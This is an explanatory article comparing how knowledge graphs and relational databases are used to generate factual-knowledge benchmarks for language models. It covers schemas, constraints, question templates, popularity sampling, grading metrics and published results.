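# Testing language models with questions generated from knowledge graphs, compared with questions generated from databases

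## How the same fact is stored in a graph and in a database

A language model is a program that has learned to predict how text continues by training on very large amounts of text. From that text it also learns facts, such as who directed a film or which country a city belongs to. Researchers measure how many facts a model has retained, and how often it makes them up, by asking it questions and comparing its responses with known answers. A benchmark is a set of such questions and a method of grading the responses. People can write the questions by hand, but many benchmarks now come from programs that read facts from a structured store and insert them into question templates. Most of these programs use a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between things. Others use a relational database, which stores facts in tables with columns fixed in advance.

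### Why programs write the questions

The most obvious reason to generate questions automatically is cost. *ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which argues for using databases, describes benchmarks written by human annotators as expensive and hard to scale. For example, according to *OKBench* (2025), authors and freelancers wrote the roughly 600 questions about changing facts in FreshQA, and a single team has to keep revising the answers by hand.

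Without that revision, the answers go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions whose answers can change in five popular factual benchmarks, and compared the official answers with the results of a web search in July 2025. Depending on the benchmark, between 24% and 64% of those answers no longer matched. One benchmark from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that answered India was marked wrong. The percentages are rough because the search procedure also made mistakes (human checkers found that about 90% of its answers fitted the evidence it had retrieved), but errors on that scale would not explain most of the mismatches.

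Benchmark questions can also leak into the training data of the models they are meant to test, because researchers publish benchmarks on the internet, where developers collect training text. Deng and colleagues looked for this leakage in 2024 by hiding answer options in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to supply them. GPT-4 produced the exact wording 57% of the time, which *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites as a sign of substantial memorisation.

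Generating questions by program helps with all of this, provided the builder keeps generating new ones. The software in *Dynamic-KGQA* (2025) produces different question-answer pairs on each run for this reason, but many builders don't do this. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, note that older graph-based sets such as FreebaseQA came from one frozen copy of a graph, and a frozen set can age and leak much as a hand-written one does. *IRB* (2026) reports that most newer factual tests also remain static or depend on manual updates. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), after reviewing studies of leakage, cautions that a recent date does not prove a test is free of leaks. A question has leaked if the question itself was in the model's training data. If the training data only stated the fact, such as who directed a film, the model has learned something that the test should reward.

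### One film, stored twice

Oh and colleagues use the film *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* as an example, and it can illustrate storage in both graphs and databases. The film came out in 2001 and runs for 152 minutes. Its director, Chris Columbus, was born in 1958.

A knowledge graph can hold these facts as four triples. A triple is one fact in three parts, written (subject, relation, object):

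- (Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone, release year, 2001)
- (Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone, running time, 152 minutes)
- (Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone, director, Chris Columbus)
- (Chris Columbus, birth year, 1958)

A drawing of the graph would show the film and the man as dots, or nodes, and each relation as a labelled arrow. Chris Columbus is the object of one triple and the subject of another, so the arrows form a path. Real graphs usually use codes instead of names, to distinguish things that share a name. In Wikidata, a large public graph, the footballer Lionel Messi is Q615 and the relation "country of citizenship" is P27, as Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues show in *Formalizing and Validating Wikidata's Property Constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*.

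A relational database can hold the same facts in two tables, one for films and one for directors.

**Movie**

| title | year | director | length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone | 2001 | Chris Columbus | 152 |

**Director**

| name | birth year |
|---|---|
| Chris Columbus | 1958 |

Each row is a record. Somebody had to choose the columns before entering any data and write them down as a schema, in this case Movie(title, year, director, length) and Director(name, birth year). More generally, a schema declares what kinds of entities, attributes and links a store may contain. It usually comes with integrity constraints, which are rules the data must satisfy.

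The simplest such rule concerns the key, a column or group of columns whose values identify a single row. In the Movie table, the key is the title and year together, because a remake can have the same title as the original. In the Director table, the key is the director's name.

A functional dependency, written X → Y, is the rule that records which agree on X must also agree on Y. In symbols, for any two rows r and s, if r[X] = s[X] then r[Y] = s[Y]. For films the database might declare

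title, year → director, length

which means that anyone who knows a film's title and year has exactly one director and one length left to find. That is a convenient property if you want to ask a question and grade the answer by program.

Whether a dependency holds is also partly a matter of choice. IMDb, an online film catalogue, gives the running time of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* as 152 minutes, and 159 for an extended version. Anyone who declares that title and year determine length has chosen to record only one version. The same dependency rules out a film with two directors, at least if each director has a separate row, and name → birth year rules out two directors who share a name. Oh and colleagues leave it to the owner of the database to decide whether a constraint should hold. That seems right, but it means that a constraint can guarantee that a question has a single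 answer without ensuring that the answer is true.

A foreign key constraint links the two tables by requiring every value in the director column of Movie to exist as a key in Director. If a clerk enters a film with its director's name misspelt as "Chris Colombus", the database rejects the row because the Director table has no such name.

Some questions need both tables, such as whether the director of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* (2001) was born in the 1950s. Answering this one takes two hops, where a hop is one step from an entity to a linked fact. In the graph, a program looks for a person who fits (film, director, ?person) and then for a year that fits (?person, birth year, ?year). Users can write such patterns in SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs of triples. In the database, the program joins the tables by matching each film's director to the row with the same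 name, and the joined table obeys a longer dependency (title, year → birth year). Both methods reach the birth year through Chris Columbus, who isn't named in the question.

A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, so some benchmarks also require a rationale, the model's explanation of its answer. For example, four models might respond to the question about the director's birth. The first answers yes and names Chris Columbus. The second answers yes but names Alfonso Cuarón, who directed a later film in the series. The third names Columbus but gets the birth year wrong and answers no. The fourth says it does not know. Answer accuracy, the share of responses whose final answer is correct, is 50%. Rationale accuracy, the share whose explanation contains the required facts (here, the name Columbus), is also 50%, though only the first response is right on both counts. The hallucination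 rate in these benchmarks is the share of all responses that give a wrong final answer, and admitting ignorance does not count as wrong. The rate here is 25%, because only the third response counts. The second names the wrong director, but its final answer is correct.

### The graphs that benchmark builders use

The phrase "knowledge graph" dates back to at least 1972, but *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces its modern use to 2012, when Google announced a graph of that name to support its search engine. Companies keep many of these graphs private, but benchmark builders mostly use four that anyone can, or once could, download.

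Volunteers built Freebase, a general-purpose graph. Google bought it and later shut it down, but question sets based on old copies are still in circulation. DBpedia consists of facts that programs extract from Wikipedia, mostly from the boxes of key data beside its articles. YAGO also began as an automatic extraction from Wikipedia, but its developers put more effort into sorting the entities into a hierarchy of classes. Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2012, takes its facts directly from volunteer editors and their bots. By early 2023 it had more than 100 million items and about 14 billion triples.

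### What "schema-free" means

Oh and colleagues describe knowledge graphs as having a "schema-less design". For example, to record who wrote the film's music, the builder only has to add one triple to the graph, (Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone, composer, John Williams). The database needs a new column for every film, or a new table. One of the practitioners interviewed for *Knowledge Graphs in Practice* (2023) gave this as a reason for preferring graphs: "you can simply add in an edge".

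Hogan and colleagues give a longer example, in which an imaginary tourist board starts with a single table of events, with columns for name, venue, type, start and end. The board then finds events with names in several languages, events at several venues, and events with no end date yet. To fix each problem, it has to remodel the tables and reload the data. After enough changes, it has split the table into small ones that each pair an event with one attribute, and has more or less built a graph. The Harry Potter film would cause a similar problem, because it has a British and an American title and the title is part of the key.

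A database can imitate a graph if its designers give up enough structure, but that structure protects against errors. A bare graph doesn't require a birth year, and it lets someone add (Chris Columbus, birth year, 1985) alongside the correct triple, which gives 1958. A program that writes questions from such a graph may use the wrong year and mark correct answers as errors. A rule that allowed only one value per property would exclude true facts, because Messi has two correct triples for country of citizenship, Spain and Argentina. A program needs some further rule about citizenships and birth years to tell the two cases apart.

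Large graphs have further rules. Many have an ontology, which Scherp, Groener and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Web*, define informally as a description of concepts and their relationships. DBpedia has an ontology, and *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) classes all four of the graphs above as having a schema.

Hogan and colleagues distinguish between a semantic schema, which software uses to infer new facts, and a validating schema, which it uses to check existing ones. Suppose the rule is that a film's director must be a person, and someone enters the studio Warner Bros. as the director. Software that applies the rule as a semantic schema will conclude that Warner Bros. is a person. Software that applies it as a validating schema will report an error, unless another entry already lists the studio as a person. Only the validating schema resembles a database's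 constraints.

Wikidata is somewhere in between. It has no single predefined ontology, but Ferranti and colleagues estimate that 99% of its properties (its term for relations) have at least one constraint, such as the rule that an item should have only one value for a given property. When an editor enters a value that breaks a constraint, the software saves the value and displays a warning, according to a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata's developers track their work. Wikidata's help page, which Peel (2022) quotes in *Constraint-a-thon*, describes constraints as "hints, not firm restrictions". "Schema-free" is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on both whether anyone has declared a rule and whether the software rejects data that breaks it. Databases also vary in which rules are declared, and they enforce only the constraints that their designers declared.

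### When a fact is missing

Emma Watson appears in *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, but neither the four triples nor the two tables contain anything about the cast. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing fact is false, so the answer to whether she appears in it is "no", while under the open-world assumption a missing fact may still be true, so the answer is "unknown". Hogan and colleagues associate the closed-world assumption with classical database systems and recommend the open-world assumption as the default for large, incomplete graphs.

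The closed-world assumption can lead to the right answer. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* gives the example of a graph with no link between Leonard Nimoy and *Star Wars*, from which a closed-world reader correctly concludes that Nimoy was not in the film. Either assumption can also be applied to either format, since a table can lack rows just as a graph can lack links. Hogan and colleagues describe a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats only certain parts of a graph as complete. For example, one might treat the Harry Potter data as complete for directors but not for actors.

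This matters for benchmarks whenever the grader has to mark an answer wrong. A model asked to name a film by Chris Columbus may well reply *Home Alone*. That is true, but a program that treats the small store above as complete will reject it. Asking who directed *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* is safer. If title and year determine the director, and the stored name is right, then every other name is wrong, even if the store leaves out many other facts.

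Oh and colleagues argue that databases make better tests because only relational databases have integrity constraints. They say these constraints protect the data, link facts into longer questions and identify what a sound rationale has to mention. Builders who use graphs get a much wider range of facts with far less preparation, and constraint languages for graphs do exist. The two sides disagree about whether those languages, and the rules that graph communities already declare, can serve the same purposes, and about how much worse a test is if they can't.

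## The case for knowledge graphs: broad coverage from simple facts

The main attraction of a knowledge graph is that a few hundred question templates can cover millions of facts. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a copy of DBpedia with 16.9 million triples about 4.9 million entities, but only 633 relations. A single template for birthplaces covered nearly 1.5 million of those triples. The graph already includes films, mountains, battles and football clubs, so test builders don't have to choose subjects in advance. With databases, they would have to find one for each subject and declare its constraints before generating questions.

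### From a triple to a question

Most graph-based benchmarks follow roughly the same procedure. The builder chooses entities, discards relations that would make poor questions and writes templates for the rest. A program fills in the templates, adds false options or false statements if the format needs them, asks a model the questions and grades the answers.

Deciding which relations to discard takes judgement. For *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) generated questions from DBpedia and several other sources. They dropped attributes that were too vague to ask about (DBpedia's "see also"), likely to change (the last rocket launched) or meaningful only within one source (a film's average rating on IMDb), as well as attributes whose value is a picture. For *KGLens*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2023) extracted three smaller graphs from Wikidata, about countries, NBA basketball teams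 and recent films, and set aside about 13,700 of the 32,900 triples as not interesting enough to ask about. People therefore still choose what to ask, much as a database designer chooses columns, but they choose after someone else has collected the data.

Language models now write many of the templates. For DBpedia, Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT a few sample triples for each relation, asked it to draft a question with a blank in it, and corrected the drafts by hand. Liu and colleagues did much the same with GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues instead had a model write each question individually, without templates. They also gave the model other names for each entity so that its questions would distinguish, for example, Waterloo in Ontario from Waterloo in Iowa. Human checkers found 97.7% of the questions sensible.

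Templates are cheaper, but one mistake in a template affects every triple that uses it. Liu and colleagues list the template "{head} is a character in a movie or play {tail}" for DBpedia's relation "starring", where the head is the triple's subject and the tail is its object. In DBpedia, the subject of this relation is the film and the object is the actor, so the program would produce statements such as "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone is a character in a movie or play Emma Watson". The relation accounts for about 541,000 triples, or 3% of the graph, and the mistake remained after a manual review.

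### One fact, three kinds of question

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, turned each triple into questions of three kinds. From (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii), a program following their method can produce:

- a true/false question, which asks whether the statement "The birth place of Barack Obama is Hawaii" is correct (for a false version, the program replaces Hawaii with some other entity, such as Chicago)
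- a multiple-choice question, "Where was Barack Obama born?", with Hawaii and three wrong entities as the options
- a short-answer question, which is the same question without the options

They did this for about 121,000 triples from four collections, two of them general, one biological and one medical. The result was about 243,000 true/false questions, 121,000 multiple-choice questions and 81,000 short-answer questions. Each triple gives two true/false questions, one with a true statement and one with a false statement. There are fewer short-answer questions, presumably because several triples can share one. For example, if a drug treats four diseases, a single question asks for all of them.

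To grade a short answer, the program checks whether the model's answer appears in the stored answer, or the other way round. It also has to deal with models that decline to answer, so Luo and colleagues calculate two percentages and combine them:

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect)

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + abstained)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, matters when a model leaves many questions unanswered. On one set of true/false questions, Google's small model FLAN-T5-XL had a precision of 75%, almost as high as ChatGPT's 77%. But it answered only about 27% of the questions, so its recall was 20% and its F1 score 32%. ChatGPT answered far more and had an F1 score of 65%.

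The question format has a large effect on the score. In that set, which covered when and where people were born and where they died, ChatGPT was right on 77% of the true/false statements it was willing to judge, and on 51% of the multiple-choice questions it answered when they were phrased as ordinary questions. It attempted only about a tenth of the short-answer questions and got a fifth of those right. All three formats tested the same facts, and some of the difference comes from guessing, which earns 50% on true/false questions and 25% on questions with four options. A score on such a test therefore doesn't show what share of the facts the model knows.

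The wrong options also affect how hard a question is. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about Obama's birthplace, which could offer Hawaii, Chicago, New York and Los Angeles, or Hawaii, China, Japan and Russia. The second version is easier, although both test the same triple. They avoid this problem by using only true/false statements, but they still have to pick an entity for each false statement, and a random pick often makes the statement absurd and occasionally makes it true.

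Zheng and colleagues choose false answers more carefully. Their program collects every object that Wikidata lists for a relation, removes those listed for the subject of the question, and chooses from the rest. For example, Wikidata records that Obama studied at both Columbia University and Harvard Law School, so the program would never offer Harvard as a false answer about where he studied. It might offer Yale, which is more plausible than a mountain or a film. They also restrict open questions to those with fewer than ten recorded answers, because questions with hundreds of correct answers are impractical to grade. These steps remove many bad questions without a schema, but they rely on Wikidata having recorded the true answers.

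### Popular and obscure entities

The builder also has to decide how to choose entities to ask about, and even random selection can favour some kinds over others. IMDb lists more than 7.5 million titles, most of which hardly anyone has heard of, so a program that gives each title an equal chance will ask mostly about obscure ones. Giving each triple an equal chance instead favours entities with many triples, which tend to be the famous ones.

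Sun and colleagues dealt with this by sorting entities into three groups by popularity, which they measured by votes for titles on IMDb, ratings for books on Goodreads, citations for academic papers, and triples for entities in DBpedia. The "head" contains the most popular entities that together account for a third of the total popularity, the "torso" contains those that account for the next third, and the "tail" contains the rest. In their example, one entity has a popularity of 8, one has 4, two have 2 each and eight have 1 each, for a total of 24. The head is the first entity, the torso is the next three and the tail is the last eight.

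Real data is far more lopsided. The head contains 767 of IMDb's titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7,536,000. Sun and colleagues drew the same number of entities from each group for every template, so a third of the questions about films concern the 767 best-known titles. The questions would fairly reflect what people ask if people ask about films in proportion to their popularity, but they poorly represent IMDb as a whole, because almost all of its titles are in the tail.

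The complete benchmark has 18,171 questions from 423 templates:

| Subject | Source | Templates | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | IMDb | 13 | 3,093 |
| Books | Goodreads | 4 | 3,000 |
| Academic research | MAG and DBLP, two catalogues of papers | 13 | 2,946 |
| Everything else | DBpedia | 393 | 9,132 |

About half of the questions therefore come from sources other than DBpedia. IMDb, for instance, publishes its data as tables. Sun and colleagues treat an entry in such a table as a triple, with the film as the subject, the column name as the relation and the cell's contents as the object. "Graph-based" therefore often describes the form of the questions, and readers can infer little from it about how the facts were stored. An objection to DBpedia's loose structure doesn't apply to the questions drawn from other sources.

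Some of the questions include a detail that works much like a database key, identifying which item is meant. One asks who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The stored answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 answered Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a different novel with the same title. Without the year in the question, GPT-4's answer would have been correct.

Models had to answer in as few words as possible and to reply "unsure" if they didn't know. Besides accuracy (A) and the hallucination rate (H), which here includes partly wrong answers, Sun and colleagues report a missing rate (M), the share of responses that are empty or admit ignorance. Every response counts towards exactly one of the three, so

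A + H + M = 100%

ChatGPT acted as the LLM judge, deciding whether each response was correct by comparing it with the stored answer. Sun and colleagues checked 840 of these decisions by hand and agreed with 98% of them. The grading was very easy because the answers were short and ChatGPT was given the correct one.

The best model they tested was the GPT-4 of 2023, with these results:

| Entities | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Missing rate |
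|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
| Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
| All | 30.9% | 19.7% | 49.4% |

GPT-4 gave fewer correct answers about obscure entities, but also fewer wrong ones, because it more often answered that it was unsure. The hallucination rate of Meta's Llama 2 70B instead rose from 30.3% on the head to 38.6% on the tail. An older Meta model, LLaMA 33B, almost never answered that it was unsure, and it gave wrong answers to 80% of questions. Reporting only accuracy would hide these differences.

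The effect of an entity's popularity varied by domain. For films, GPT-4's accuracy was 59.3% on the head, 55.0% on the torso and 10.9% on the tail. For books, it was 22.8%, 24.3% and 16.9%, so accuracy fell only on the tail. The popularity of the relation made no consistent difference.

The exact percentages also depend on the prompt. Sun and colleagues gave each model two example questions. When they replaced the answerable example with one from the same template as the real question, ChatGPT's accuracy on the head rose by 8.9 percentage points and its hallucination rate by 7.5. The closer example apparently made it guess more often. The order of head, torso and tail stayed the same under each prompt they tried, so that ordering is more reliable than any single figure.

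### The whole graph, or only its hardest parts

Eighteen thousand questions is a small sample of a graph like DBpedia. Liu and colleagues wanted to test a model on all 16.9 million triples, but Llama 2 70B took about eleven seconds to respond to each statement, even with four graphics processors. At that speed, a single pass through the true statements would take about six years.

Their system, GraphEval, predicts most of the model's replies instead of asking for them. They first put 2,000 true and 2,000 false statements to the model, three times each, and recorded whether it usually replied "true", "false" or "I don't know". They then trained a much smaller network, called a judge model, to predict the reply from the hidden states, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads a text. Sun and colleagues had instead used ChatGPT to grade finished answers. On one graphics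 processor, the judge model processed about 118 statements a second, which cuts the six years to about 40 hours.

The judge's forecasts can be wrong. On statements that Liu and colleagues had kept out of its training, its F1 score was between about 0.85 and 0.93 for the three Llama 2 models. The method is fast partly because the hidden states always came from the smallest model in the family, with 7 billion parameters, even when the judge was predicting the replies of the one with 70 billion. It seems unlikely that such a judge could detect whether the larger model has learned a specific obscure fact. More likely, it has learned which kinds of statement the larger model tends to accept or decline. That may be good enough for comparing subjects, but it is less suitable for finding individual errors. The method also needs access to hidden states, which the developers of closed models don't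 provide.

To calculate a score, the program compares the predicted reply to a true triple with the predicted replies to its false versions:

score = max(0, F − average of F′)

For correctness, F is 1 if the model would accept the true statement and 0 otherwise, and F′ is 1 for each false statement that it would fail to reject. A model that called everything true would score 1 − 1 = 0. Llama 2 13B scored 0.959 on this measure, which looks very high, while the larger Llama 2 70B scored 0.006 after replying "I don't know" to 3,536 of the 4,000 sample statements. The larger model knew somewhat more than its score suggests, since it got 11.8% of the answers right when Sun and colleagues asked it short-answer questions.

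GraphEval also found no strong correlation between a model's performance and the popularity of the entities, whether it measured popularity by links in the graph or by Wikipedia page views. This seems to contradict the results for the head and the tail. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues averaged the popularity of the subject and the object, so an unknown person born in London would count as fairly popular. Another is that a model can reject many random false statements without knowing anything about the person. Sun and colleagues measured the popularity of the entity in the question and made the model produce the answer, which seems the better test of whether popularity matters.

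Zheng and colleagues instead tried to ask as few questions as possible. Their program looks for the triples that a model is most likely to get wrong. For each triple, it keeps a Beta distribution, which represents uncertainty about the probability that the model will fail. The distribution has two parameters: α, which goes up with each wrong answer, and β, which goes up with each right one. Both start at 1, so every failure probability is equally likely at first and the average is α / (α + β) = 1/2. One wrong answer raises the average to 2/3, and one right answer lowers it to 1/3.

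In each round the program draws a random value from every triple's distribution and asks about the 64 triples with the highest values. It then updates those triples and their neighbours in the graph, on the assumption that a model that is wrong about one fact is probably unreliable on related ones. Because the draws are random, the program keeps returning to known weak spots but also tries triples it has little data on. On the NBA graph, it located the hardest triples as accurately as four and a half passes through the whole graph, with 65% of the computing. Rows in a plain table of facts also share values, but here the program uses the graph's links to choose which other triples to update.

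Human evaluators put the accuracy of the program's grading at 95.7%. GPT-4 had the highest average "win rate", answering 79.7% of the examined triples correctly more often than not. This result is also for an old model, and it isn't comparable with GPT-4's 30.9% from Sun and colleagues, because many of the questions were yes-or-no and the program searched for the model's failures.

### Three facts at a time

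The questions so far each test one fact, but those in Robertson and colleagues' benchmark, which is based on facts from Wikidata, test three. The researchers pick an entity and request an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The question gives his years of birth and death to distinguish him from other people with the same name.

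The program chooses entities afresh for each test, and favours less common types such as paintings over the very common ones, such as people. It ignores relations like "image", "given name" and "official website", picks three of the others at random, and skips the entity if there aren't three. One test might therefore be harder than the next. To correct for this, Robertson and colleagues estimate the difficulty D of each question:

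D = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − P)))

Q is the average difficulty of the three relations, which they estimated from the scores of 34 models in a trial run. P is the popularity of the entity on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines seven statistics, including page views, the length of the Wikipedia article and the number of linked entities, with an allowance for the type of entity. The constant α (unrelated to the α in the Beta distribution) controls how steeply difficulty rises. Suppose that α is 4 and Q is 0.6. An obscure entity with P = 0.1 then gives D = 0.88, and a famous one with P = 0.9 gives D = 0.23. The final score, called weighted accuracy, is

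weighted accuracy = accuracy × (difficulty of this test / average difficulty of all tests)

In a trial of the formula, questions it rated harder tended to get lower scores, but the rank correlation was only −0.40, where −1 would be perfect. The weighting did no harm, but it reduced the typical variation between runs only from 2.57 to 2.45 percentage points, because with 150 questions in each run there was little unfairness to remove.

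Grading a 200-word answer is harder than grading a name, and the benchmark does it in two stages. A small language model first checks whether the response declines to answer. If it doesn't, the benchmark compares the response with a description of the entity from Wikipedia. The similarity score is based 70% on meaning and 30% on word overlap. A response that scores below a threshold gets no points, because the model has apparently described the wrong thing.

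The second stage checks the three facts. A program turns each triple into a sentence, and a model trained to recognise whether one text implies another checks the response for that fact. If this model doesn't find it, a general language model checks too. A third model makes the final decision if the first two contradict each other, which happened for about 1% of facts.

Nine students repeated parts of this work by hand. They agreed with the first stage on 79.19% of responses at its strictest threshold, and with the second stage on 87.74% of facts. Robertson and colleagues prefer a looser threshold for the first stage, even though agreement drops to 77.98%, because the strict one wrongly rejects about 27% of good responses and the looser one only about 5%. Both stages beat GPT-3.5 acting as a judge, but they fall well short of the 98% that Sun and colleagues reported for short answers. Longer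 responses reveal more about what a model knows, but the grader makes more mistakes on them.

Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models, giving each ten runs of 150 questions. The table shows some of the results. "Wrong entity" is the share of attempted responses that failed the first stage, and "wrong or missing facts" is the share of requested facts that failed the second.

| Model | Weighted accuracy | Declined to answer | Wrong entity | Wrong or missing facts |
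|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4 | 63.7% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.6% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 2.0% | 14.2% | 27.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.4% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.7% | 36.9% | 10.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.6% | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 2.5% | 60.2% | 51.7% |

The five smallest models described the wrong entity in an average of 55% of attempted responses, compared with about 12% for the larger commercial models. The share of wrong or missing facts fell less, from about 52% to 27%. A strong model's typical failure is therefore a fluent, mostly accurate paragraph with one bad detail, which a reader is unlikely to notice. About 40% of the stronger models' responses had exactly one such error. Testing only one fact per entity could not have revealed this pattern.

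The headline scores need careful reading, however, because they include credit for refusals. A response can earn up to three points, one for each fact, and declining to answer earns one point. A model that refused every question would score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models. Roughly a third of GPT-5 mini's score comes from refusals. Rewarding a model for admitting that it doesn't know is reasonable, but the size of the reward is arbitrary, and a different choice would change the ranking.

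Robertson and colleagues also count a fact as hallucinated if the response omits it. But a model that describes Robin Williams correctly and leaves out his children has failed to follow an instruction, which is a different error from making up a fact about them.

### Graphs made from text

All of these benchmarks only cover facts that someone has already entered in a data store. Two systems from 2026 remove that limit by extracting a small graph from ordinary text and generating questions from it.

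*KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds a knowledge graph around a topic the user names. The program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, has GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarise them, and extracts triples from the summary. It repeats this for each new entity, up to a set number of steps from the topic. It then follows a path through the graph and has GPT-4o-mini write a multiple-choice question about it. Longer paths are supposed to make harder questions, so the user can choose the difficulty. The program saves the graph, so it can make more sets of questions without processing the passages again. Amanlou and colleagues used it to produce six sets on history, biology and mathematics, with about 3,600 questions in total.

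Since no community of editors has checked these triples, the program has to check them. It compares the types of the entities with those in Wikidata and discards triples that don't fit. It later keeps only questions that are grammatical, on topic and answerable from the evidence, with one correct answer and distinct options. But GPT-4o-mini extracts the facts, writes the questions and also judges them, and a model may well miss its own mistakes.

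*IRB* stays closer to human-written sources. Its program finds Wikipedia sentences that cite a reference, rewrites them so that they make sense on their own, and checks that the cited page supports them. It converts each sentence into a graph, hides one entity, and has a language model write a question whose answer is that entity. If the hidden entity of one graph appears in another, the program can join the two into a two-hop question. It can also introduce an error, such as a changed surname, to test whether models detect that the question makes no sense.

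From 2,000 articles about recent subjects, this method produced 1,838 questions in 16 hours for about $18. Annotators examined 200 of them and accepted 189. Of the rest, ten were badly worded and one had an answer that was wrong or not unique. No table of these facts existed beforehand, and many of them were less than a year old. This is a strong argument for using graphs to build tests that cover recent events in general, even if the graph is only a temporary step between the articles and the questions.

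The questions were difficult for models that had to rely on memory. GPT-5 answered 39.4% of the one-hop questions and 29.0% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 28.3% and 20.2% for GPT-4.1. When the program also supplied documents from a search, GPT-5's scores rose to 83.5% and 71.0%. The models in this test and in the one by Robertson and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones. But no model can answer from memory about events after its training data ends. GPT-5 correctly answered 48.4% of the questions whose evidence dated from 2024 and 30.4% of those from 2025.

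## The case for relational databases: constraints that supply both question and check

Most of the graph-based tests above grade only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same credit as an answer the model knew. Oh and colleagues designed ERBench to distinguish the two. Each model has to explain its answer, and the database's constraints determine which name the explanation must contain.

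### From a dependency to a question

To make a question from a functional dependency X → Y, the program picks a row, puts its X values into a template and leaves out the Y value. Every row with the same X values must have the same Y value, so the program can look for that one value in the explanation.

For films, the dependency is

released year, star, director → title

Oh and colleagues illustrate it with a row that contains 1997, Leonardo DiCaprio, James Cameron and *Titanic*. The program generates a question about whether Cameron directed a 1997 film starring DiCaprio. The answer must be yes, because the details come from a real row, and the explanation must mention *Titanic*.

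They wrote one such template for each of five subjects:

| Subject | Records | The question gives | The explanation must name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 1,485 | director, star, release year | the film |
| Football | 1,500 | club, shirt number, nationality | the player |
| Airports | 1,500 | latitude, longitude | the airport |
| Songs | 1,500 | title, release year | the artist |
| Books | 1,500 | author, publication date | the book |

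The football questions are all about 2019, because players change clubs and shirt numbers. Each dependency is also an assumption about the world, and the film dependency fails if a director makes two films with the same star in one year.

### Negated and multiple-choice questions

A model could score 100% on these questions by always answering yes. The program therefore also asks a negated version of each question, such as whether it is true that no film from 1997 has this star and director. The correct answer is then no, and the explanation must still mention *Titanic*.

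Oh and colleagues rejected a more obvious way to get questions with the answer no, such as replacing 1997 with 1983, because the altered details would no longer match any row. The dependency would give no title to look for, so somebody would have to read the whole explanation to judge it.

The multiple-choice questions use dependencies that run from the name of a thing to its details. For films this is

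title, released year → director, country of origin, genre

The program gives the model a film's title and year and lists a value for each of the other columns, with one value changed. The model has to find the false option. For *Avatar* (2009), the options might be that James Cameron directed it, that it comes from the United States, and that it is an animated film. The last is false because the genre column only distinguishes animation from everything else, and the table classes *Avatar* as not animated. The program asks each question in three wordings and averages the results, because small changes in phrasing can affect a model's answer.

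These questions are easier in one important respect, because they name the film, whereas the yes-or-no questions describe it and leave the model to identify it. Guessing also helps more with the questions about songs, which have only two options, than with those about football and airports, which have four.

### Joining tables to hide a step

A foreign key lets the program write questions that require several facts to answer. Suppose there are two tables, R(X, Y) and S(Y, Z), where X is the key of R and every Y value in R must also appear in S. The program joins the tables and writes a question that mentions only X and Z. The model needs Y to connect X to Z, so Y becomes the required keyword.

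In the earlier question about whether the Harry Potter film's director was born in the 1950s, X is the film's title and year, Y is Chris Columbus and Z is his birth year. The foreign key guarantees that Columbus has a row in the Director table, so the program can always look up a film's director. The dependency from the director's name to the birth year guarantees that the program finds only one birth year for him.

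The same step can be repeated with more tables. Oh and colleagues built three-hop questions by joining tables of footballers, clubs and Olympic host cities. One question is whether Lionel Messi's club in 2019 was in a city that has hosted the Summer Olympics. A full explanation would name FC Barcelona, the city of Barcelona and 1992. In principle the chain can be as long as the database allows, without anyone having to write an answer key.

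### Matching names and skipping unfamiliar ones

The program checks an explanation by searching it for the required name. Models don't always write names as the table does, so the string matching allows for some variants, such as "Harry J. Potter" for "Harry Potter". Sun and colleagues had used ChatGPT for this check, but Oh and colleagues decided against that because a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models.

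They also tried to distinguish between a model not knowing about something and making things up. They argue that it may be fairer not to test a model on films it has never encountered, so before the test they asked each model whether it knew each item. For the yes-or-no questions, they used a single prompt to ask whether the model knew a particular film, whether a named person directed it, and so on through the relevant columns. They counted the item as known only if the model answered yes to every part.

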